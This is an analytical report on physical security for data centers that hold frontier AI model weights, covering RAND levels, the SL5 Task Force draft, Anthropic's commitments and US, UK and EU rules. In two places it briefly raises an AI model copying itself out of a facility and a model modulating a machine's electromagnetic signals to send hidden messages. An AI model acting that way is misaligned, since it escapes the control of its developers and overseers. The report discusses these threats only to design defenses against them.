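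The draft restates RAND's general measures more precisely, as additions to NIST's catalogue of controls. It requires access control vestibules, limits on unescorted entry and protection against signal leakage, all of which FedRAMP's baselines omit. It also covers the threat of an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building, which RAND's benchmarks didn't. The draft has no measures specifically for this threat yet, but many defenses against spies would also help.

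The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* on June 4, 2026, but kept it at version 0.1. The building rules are the same as in the March draft.

Other guidance is less demanding. RAND's later *Baseline Security Controls* lists badges, biometrics, guards and surveillance, which Google, Microsoft and AWS already describe. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centers, SP 800-239, covers threats including insiders and shared buildings, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

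### Red Zones and ICD 705

The draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms for the most sensitive classified information. The directive dates from 2010 and is public. According to SIA (2026), the trade association for the security industry, the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that all US SCIFs meet it by the end of 2028.

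Thiergart and colleagues apply part of ICD 705 to what they call a Red Zone, a hardened area where staff may store or process protected model information. Any system with network access to that information must be in a Red Zone, including a researcher's computer in a distant office. A Black Zone has no network path to the information and can be in the same building. The parts of ICD 705 that apply depend on whether the developer wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, rogue AI models and the theft of research methods.

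A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, so that an intruder can't crawl under a raised floor or over a false ceiling, as might be possible with some colocation cages. Pipes, ducts and cables can pass through only if the barrier stays intact. Windows aren't allowed unless a safety code requires them, in which case they can't open and must block radio and light signals. The walls must also muffle sound so that nobody outside can overhear a conversation, which probably matters more in an office than in a data hall with loud fans.

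The draft requires cables from the machines that hold weights to run through hardened pipes or cable carriers with alarms once they leave the room, which makes it harder to attach a tap unnoticed. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft includes encrypted traffic too.

### Vestibules, pairs and escorts

Every entrance and exit of a Red Zone needs an access control vestibule with multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person. These measures are meant to stop tailgating and the use of borrowed badges.

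They don't stop a dishonest employee with a valid badge, so the draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times. If each of 100 people with permission to enter independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping an attacker in a given year, the chance that at least one helps is about 1%, but the chance that at least two do is about 0.005%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because one corrupt employee can recruit another and an honest colleague may not notice what the dishonest one is doing.

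Only people with the highest of five private clearance levels can enter without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and people one level down, needs an escort with that clearance at all times, and staff must log all their activities. This would stop contractors from working alone at a rack, which some approved contractors may be able to do today.

To get the highest clearance, an employee fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the US government's, and the company interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 13 months. But a private company can't search intelligence files for signs that a foreign state has recruited someone. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and that developers may need government help.

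### Alarms and response times

A Red Zone needs alarm sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is left in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. A running AI rack can't be locked in a safe, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies to data halls.

Based on the US military's sample delays, an intruder who sets off the alarm at a hardened inner door needs another 5 to 7 minutes to get in and finish the work, so a 5-minute response is about right and a 15-minute one is far too slow. Even with a sensor on the outer wall, which could add a minute or two of warning, a 15-minute limit makes sense only if the container itself delays the intruder for much of that time.

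The draft's main advantage over the common audit standards is that it sets a maximum response time, which none of them do. But a fast response doesn't help against a technician who never triggers an alarm, so the two-person rule is still needed.

### TEMPEST and shielded racks

A spy with the right equipment may be able to learn something about a computer's data from the electromagnetic signals it gives off or from how its power use varies with its work. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its standards against this kind of spying. RAND's SL4 calls for protection against only the simplest such attacks, mainly by keeping untrusted devices and people at a distance. At SL5, the draft requires radio shielding around the whole Red Zone, equipment that smooths the zone's power supply, and a ban on wireless devices inside.

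The machines with direct access to weights get a second shield. They sit in Weight Enclaves, the most isolated parts of the developer's network, and their racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of it. In open air, that would cut the distance at which a receiver could pick up the signal by a factor of about 100,000. A receiver that worked from a kilometer away would have to be about a centimeter from the shielded rack. (The simple formula breaks down that close to the source, so this is only an illustration.)

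It is less clear how much these shields would protect weights. RAND cites researchers who extracted an encryption key from a PC through its electromagnetic signals, but a key may be only 256 bits long, while a 2-terabyte model has 16 trillion bits. Stealing a key this way is much more plausible than stealing a whole model. A stolen key could still be enough if the thief also has a copy of the weights encrypted with it.

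Another reason for shielded racks, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary a machine's signals to send messages out. They present this as a possibility rather than something a model has done. A developer that worries mainly about human thieves could reasonably spend money on guards and vetting before buying shielded racks.

### RAND's secure inference data center

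RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more limited kind of SL5 site that would run finished models (inference) but not train new ones. This should make isolation easier, since researchers wouldn't need to keep changing the model and its software.

The design divides the site's systems into strictly separate partitions, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. One-way links called data diodes carry information between partitions. A simple diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a detector at the other, with no way to send light back. An attacker who sent malicious instructions in through a diode couldn't bring weights out through it.

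Data must have some way out so the model can answer its users, and a diode alone can't distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights. The design therefore also uses formally verified protocols, which means engineers prove mathematically that the rules for exchanging data work as specified. It calls for only the hardware and software the site needs, because every extra feature is another possible weakness and makes the proofs harder.

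RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It would be a poor fit for a popular chatbot that searches the web and gets frequent updates. Repairs could also take longer because technicians couldn't enter freely. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND now says that developers can build these sites "today using proven technologies". In 2024 it said SL5 was impossible, but that benchmark also covered training and research, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is that the technology exists, not that a finished site has withstood an attack.

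### Comparing the frameworks with published practice

In the table below, "met" means a company's public description fits the measure, not that anyone has tested it. "Partly met" means the description covers only some doors, people or sites. "Absent" means the company's own rules or the design of the space conflict with the measure. "Not disclosed" means the public descriptions aren't enough to tell.

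| Measure | Level | Google | Microsoft | AWS | Colocation firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, and entry only for authorized people | SL2 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route | SL3 | Met | Met | Met | Partly met; a neighboring tenant may face only the cage door |
| Regular searches for hidden devices | SL3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
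| Separate room for the weights' hardware | SL4 | Not disclosed for AI halls | Not disclosed for AI halls | Not disclosed for AI halls | Met in a private suite; absent in a shared hall |
| No phones or laptops near the machines | SL4 | Not disclosed | Absent; visitors may bring both | Not disclosed | Absent in a shared hall, where neighbors install their own equipment |
| Several armed guards | SL5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly met; QTS specifies armed patrols at government sites |
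| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Draft SL5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Absent for a mesh cage; not disclosed for suites |
| Vestibules at every entry and exit | Draft SL5 | Partly met; used at some layers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for every door |
| Two people present at all times | Draft SL5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly met; Equinix offers two-person doors as a custom order |
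| Escorts for everyone without top clearance | Draft SL5 | Not disclosed | Partly met; visitors only | Partly met; visitors only | Partly met; Equinix guests stay with their host |
| Guards respond within 5 minutes | Draft SL5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Rooms and racks shielded against signal leakage | Draft SL5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

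The hyperscalers' published practice fits SL2 and part of SL3. Google, for example, describes constant patrols but doesn't say how often guards search inside the halls. Equinix's mock intrusions are the kind of test SL3 calls for.

Above SL3, the verdict on the hyperscalers is "not disclosed" for most requirements. This is weak evidence of whether they meet them, since even a company with excellent guards has reason to keep such details private. The only clear conflict with the requirements is Microsoft's rule on visitors' phones and laptops, but that rule is general, and Microsoft may have a stricter one for AI halls.

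Gaps are easier to see in colocation buildings because they follow from the design. A mesh cage can't meet the draft's construction rules, and a shared hall contains other tenants' machines. A developer that wants SL4 in a colocation building would need at least a private suite. It would also need guards of its own or from a security firm, because the SL3 rule about who runs security still applies.

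Google can inspect its own data halls and knows whether they meet SL4 when it decides where to keep its models. But a smaller developer that rents cloud servers may have little more to go on than public descriptions and an audit report. It should ask for a written answer on each undisclosed measure before assuming that a building meets SL4.

### New procedures or new walls

Operators could close some gaps with only new rules and more staff. They could ban phones, escort every contractor and search for hidden devices within weeks or months. The two-person rule would be the most expensive of these measures. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. If one technician now works alone on each shift, the operator would need 8.4 people instead. The extra people would also need the highest clearance, which many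 technicians might not get.

Closing other gaps requires new equipment or construction. An operator can fit more alarm sensors, or add a vestibule if there is space by the door. A faster response may require a guard post closer to the hall. Shielded racks are harder to add, because every cable, cooling pipe and air vent has to pass through the shield without letting signals out. Dense AI racks need a lot of cooling, so a shield designed for office computers may not work for them.

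Continuous walls and room shielding are the hardest to retrofit. Builders would have to work around live power and cooling, or the operator would have to empty the hall, leaving the accelerators idle unless it had spare space and power elsewhere. At roughly half a million dollars for a system of eight, 10,000 accelerators cost about $625 million. If they have a useful life of four years, leaving them idle for six months would waste about $78 million, before construction costs.

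Thiergart and colleagues therefore want TEMPEST protection designed into the building from the start, as far as practicable. They warn that developers can't retrofit such capabilities at short notice. The US government's schedule for ICD 705 supports this, since it gave existing SCIFs almost four years to comply. Those rooms already had to protect classified information, while a commercial data hall would usually start with less protection.

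Some of the protection has to be inside the accelerators. Manufacturers have to add the draft's tamper protection before they finalize a chip's design, so a data center operator can't add it later.

Public estimates of what SL5 would cost are very rough. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't say how much of that would go to security rather than the data center itself. An ordinary one-gigawatt site already costs about $12 billion without the chips, according to Epoch AI's cost model.

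Nevo proposes first studying which government and commercial buildings are suitable for retrofitting, then setting up small pilot sites for inference. In an emergency, these sites could also house models found to be dangerous only after training. Moving a model there would protect it from then on, but a spy might already have copied it from the data hall where the developer trained it.

### What the draft leaves open

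The March draft lists its own uncertainties, and the June update's *Open Questions* repeats them. Several could change what a developer has to build.

Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a Red Zone is good enough. That person may be under pressure to open an expensive hall on time, and nobody outside the company has to agree. By contrast, an outside accountant signs even an ordinary SOC 2 report. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably gives much less, unless an outside team also inspects the construction and tries to break in. Construction is especially hard to check after the walls are closed.

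The draft also leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or could meet a lower standard, and which TEMPEST category should apply to Red Zones. An 80-decibel rack would let through 100 times as much signal power as a 100-decibel one, but might be much easier to cool. Tests on working AI racks could help settle how much is needed by measuring what a spy could learn at each level of shielding.

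The degree of isolation required could affect the cost even more. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own racks, room or building. If separate racks are enough, a developer might adapt part of an existing hall. If it needs a separate building, many existing campuses would need new construction. The draft also leaves open how far Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire suppression.

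Strict privacy laws in places such as California and Illinois may also prevent companies from monitoring employees closely enough, according to the draft. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign staff to the same standard as US citizens. A developer might therefore be able to build the same physical barriers at two sites but not run the same vetting program at both.

### Would such sites slow research?

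The strictest measures would make researchers' work harder. In a Weight Enclave, nobody could use an interactive coding environment, and all code would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it could run. Researchers examining a model's weights would have to plan each experiment in advance instead of trying one idea after another.

Training across several sites would be harder still. Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility and cannot have a direct network connection to another enclave. Data too large for an enclave's restricted outgoing link has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange training updates daily by carrying drives between them, but call this speculative and accept that such training may be infeasible. It would also put more drives on the road, and encryption would have to protect their data if cargo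 thieves stole them.

RAND's SL5 benchmark shows what these limits achieve. One of its two options for storing weights is a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months to leave, and would probably be outdated by then. A version compressed to one bit per parameter would take only five months, so the limit needs monitoring as well. Researchers would have to share the same 50 gigabytes for all their results. (The other option keeps the weights inside special tamperproof devices. RAND specifies level 6 of the FIPS 140-3 standard for their casing, but that standard has only four levels.)

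The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on whether the higher levels were worth their drawbacks. Measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration or company culture were the most controversial. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. One view was that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and another was that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. These were opinions, and RAND doesn't report measuring how much any of the measures would slow research.

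Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the burden by applying the strictest rules only to systems that need direct access to weights. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers and AI models can test new code in confined environments without a full human review. The draft is mainly for developers close to automating AI research, who would get more value from using their models internally than from selling access, so cutting those models off from the internet would cost less than cutting off a public chatbot.

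The objection is therefore strongest for training spread over several sites and for research that needs constant access to weights. It is weaker for a finished model that a small group uses internally, which is also the easiest case to protect. For the other cases, Nevo proposes building the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them. A developer could install the walls and shielding during construction but wait to impose the strictest working rules until a model needs them. The building would cost more, but researchers could work normally in the meantime.

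## What AI developers and governments have committed to for these buildings

AI developers publish policies on how they will protect their weights, but many of those weights are stored in buildings the developers don't own. A landlord or cloud provider has to follow a developer's policy only if a contract or law requires it.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic publishes fairly detailed security plans and relies heavily on other companies' data centers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so each of the three probably had copies of the weights running in buildings it controlled.

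Its main commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic gives its more capable models a level of protection called ASL-3, which aims to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. It excludes three groups:

- state programs that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten other groups with state-level resources
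- "sophisticated insiders", who have access to the systems that process weights

ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but it promises less. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

Anthropic has published few promises about physical security. The most specific are from October 2024, when it described non-binding plans to sweep its premises for surveillance devices and intruders, and to have testers attempt physical break-ins. RAND's SL3 calls for all three. But Anthropic didn't specify whether these premises were its offices or the data centers holding its weights. It would need a cloud provider's permission to search a server room, but not to search its own offices.

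Anthropic says an earlier version of its policy also listed "physical security measures" and reviews of suppliers' security under a lower standard, ASL-2. By February 2026, the company had decided that such lists of required controls were "overly rigid".

The February report lists physical attacks among six kinds of attack on weights, but none of the ten notable controls it names is a building security measure. The controls work mainly against hackers, and include limits on outgoing traffic, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and hardware keys for logging in. Anthropic may have physical controls that it left off the list.

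The same report shows that stricter sites exist. Anthropic runs versions of Claude for the US government on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. The most capable of these was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the clouds built for classified information held a weaker model than the commercial ones. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the government's data, but protecting weights would mean keeping the most capable models at the strictest sites.

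Anthropic's next risk report still excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop them. It expected protecting weights to become harder, partly because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies in maturity. Another reason is that stealing weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

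### Is a cloud provider's technician an insider?

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised protection against "corporate espionage teams", and he argues that this had to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with Anthropic and control the machines that run its models.

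Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 everywhere it runs its models and that "cloud environments are no different", but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He later pointed to a May 2025 amendment that excluded all sophisticated insiders. Before that, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

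The disagreement is about who counts as an insider. Version 2.2 defined a sophisticated insider as one with standing access to the systems that process weights, or one who "can request time-limited access" to them. An AWS technician who requests access to a server room for an afternoon seems to fit those words, if people outside Anthropic can be insiders at all. The discussion produced three readings:

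| Reading | Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Does the promise cover theft by a cloud technician? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition as written, including partners' staff | Anyone who has, or can request, access to the machines | No |
| An Anthropic employee's reading | People with authorized access to the weights themselves | Probably, if he has no such authorization |
| Habryka's reading | Only Anthropic's own people | Yes |

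Habryka estimated that the first reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 he had expected. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights, and thought that others who could log in to the same machines would find it hard to copy the weights. But the employee wasn't sure why the policy mentioned access to systems rather than weights, and offered to push for clearer wording. Anthropic kept almost the same definition in its February 2026 report.

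Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk over the following year, and he called the scenario unlikely. A single technician working for a foreign state is a more realistic threat than a plot by executives, but it is also unclear whether the definition includes such a technician.

Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. The requirement doesn't oblige the partner to search technicians or lock racks. Only the partner's contract with Anthropic could do that, and neither side publishes the terms.

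### Other developers, and an outside estimate

Google owns about 80% of its data center capacity, so it can apply its own policy there without a landlord's agreement. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection at SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. It reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI promises customers "industry best practices" for physical access, without naming a security level.

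The best-known outside estimate of developers' security comes from *Security*, a May talk by Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. She judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that developers don't publish their levels.

Thiergart works with developers' security teams, so her estimate is more credible than an ordinary outsider's. But it is a year and a half old, and she didn't publish the evidence for it. It also describes whole companies rather than individual buildings, so a developer with SL3 software controls could still have weights in a leased hall that meets only SL2.

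### The US standard that leaves out the building

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. A year later, NIST published the first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) to prepare for those standards. The public comment period closed on September 25, 2026.

The draft covers the computing environment: how people log in, and how the site manages machines, runs AI workloads and stores data. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel, which Guo and Tomlinson write that a "correlative initiative" will cover.

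The draft is still partly relevant to physical security. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" at shared sites, where users want to protect their data, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want to protect the site from both users and model owners. They also warn that altered firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. An operator therefore can't rely on wiping a tampered server to make it safe.

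The clearest public sign of work on the building itself is a two-day online workshop that NIST held in July 2026. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) lists facility construction and physical and personnel security among its topics. The agenda from NIST (2026) includes talks on:

- a framework for an AI data center security standard, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation
- an SL3 standard from RAND
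- "AI705", the SL5 Task Force's adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centers

Staff from the Defense Department's supercomputing program chaired the session on facilities, so NIST has heard from people with detailed proposals for walls and doors, but talks aren't binding. Guo and Tomlinson don't give a date for the physical guidance. Companies are building AI campuses quickly, so late guidance will apply mostly to buildings that are expensive to change.

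Even the finished NIST guidance would be voluntary for private companies. But NIST's documents often become requirements because agencies write them into contracts, as happened with SP 800-53, the basis for FedRAMP, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Wiley also finds that the draft gives more of the work to data center operators than to tenants or model owners, and Wiley encourages companies to ask NIST for flexibility. If NIST agrees too readily, the physical guidance could have as many blanks for companies to fill in as FedRAMP does.

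Existing federal requirements mainly affect who may own, finance or use a data center, rather than how well it is physically protected. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) tells developers and investors to prepare for government reviews of foreign investment and of sites near military installations, a Justice Department program on access to sensitive data, and export controls on chips.

Another proposal is to make AI an official critical infrastructure sector, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of protecting it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for this in August 2026. According to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), the change would give the industry access to federal services and tools. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*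 (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. The designation could help operators learn about threats, but it wouldn't by itself require them to improve physical security.

### The January 2025 rule on storing weights

The US government came closest to regulating these buildings in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was mainly an export rule for chips, but it also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Shah and Feldman explain that it limited where companies could store weights and required data centers to use certain safeguards, such as keeping weights on separate servers from other companies' data.

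That would have helped against other cloud customers, but not against a hostile tenant in the same colocation hall, where each tenant already has its own servers. RAND's SL4 goes further and requires a separate room.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Shah and Feldman call both the rule and a 2024 proposal to make cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI "effectively dead". They add that in early 2026 the administration shelved a measure against Chinese equipment in US data centers to avoid antagonizing Beijing.

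This rule lasted about four months, while a data center may operate for decades. An owner that had redesigned a building to comply would have spent money that its competitors saved, so owners may wait to see whether the next rule lasts before acting on it.

### British and European duties

The UK designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators more government support in an emergency, but doesn't specify fencing or guard numbers. NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre publish advice on securing both the building and the server floor. This advice is more specific than anything NIST has published for AI buildings, but it is voluntary, and NPSA wrote it for data centers in general.

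EU law places duties on both the developer and the building's operator. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The duty applies even if developers rent that infrastructure, so they have a legal reason to negotiate terms with their landlords.

A separate EU law on network security, NIS2, covers cloud and data center companies directly. A 2024 regulation under that law requires them to set security perimeters, control entry and monitor their premises for intruders. Its wording is close to that of ISO/IEC 27001, so it also lets the company decide which entry controls are appropriate. Unlike with ISO/IEC 27001, a regulator can penalize a company that does too little.

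### Who should set the standard, and who should pay

Owners have the best practical knowledge of their buildings, such as where the cables run and how long the guards take to respond. They can also add shielding or a vestibule cheaply while a building is still being designed. But an owner that writes its own standard can choose one it already meets. It also has the least to lose from a theft, since its contracts may limit its liability to a small fee.

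Customers can use contracts to ask for the specific security measures they need, and WilmerHale advises companies to allocate security obligations this way. A developer that leases a whole campus can probably insist on unannounced break-in tests, but a start-up renting a cage can't. The contract terms are secret, so outsiders can't easily check Clinton's assurances about Anthropic's cloud partners.

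Insurers could charge owners less if their buildings are better protected, and could send their own inspectors. IAPS argues that a common standard would let companies demonstrate their security to insurers, investors and customers. But insurers set prices from past claims, and nobody has publicly reported a theft of weights from a data center. A policy would also normally cover only the developer's own loss, not the harm to other people from a stolen model.

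The case for the state is that it represents those other people and knows more about foreign spies than any company does. It can also require companies to report incidents. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to, and that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. IAPS wants a standard introduced in phases, from today's best practices to protection against attacks by foreign states. Governments could then make it a condition of their own purchases and of export approvals.

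Government security has weaknesses too. IAPS acknowledges that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign citizens. She also thinks that restricting information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce productivity too much.

The government is still the best candidate to set the minimum standard, because none of the others has a reason to account for all the harm a theft would cause. It doesn't have to write the standard alone, since the SL5 Task Force's draft already reflects the experience of developers and colocation companies, and NIST could adopt the parts that hold up in testing.

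The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defenses by 2030, and at least $500 billion more on computing. The first figure is 0.4% of the second. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, although that may include the data centers themselves. An extra $2 billion could pay for many guards and alarms, but probably not for rebuilding data halls to keep out the most capable states.

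A developer should pay for at least the protection that is worth the money to the developer itself. The public gets most of the benefit from any further protection, so it has a reason to contribute. In the earlier invented example, a measure costs $20 million a year and saves the developer an average of $10 million a year. A public contribution of a little over $10 million a year would make the measure worth buying for the developer, and everyone else would avoid an average of $90 million a year in losses.

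As an alternative to cash, Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power to companies that reach a certain security level. A one-gigawatt campus running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of just over a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would be worth $10 million a year. She also suggests exemptions from building regulations. Some exemptions would improve security directly, since local rules have limited the height of data center fences and required operators to dim their lights at night.

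Subsidies and US regulations have much less effect abroad, where Shah and Feldman consider the risk from hostile neighbors greatest. An American developer's contract with its landlord may be the only way to apply a US standard there. The developer could write the standard into the lease and reserve the right to send its own inspectors, or keep its most capable models out of buildings whose owners refuse.
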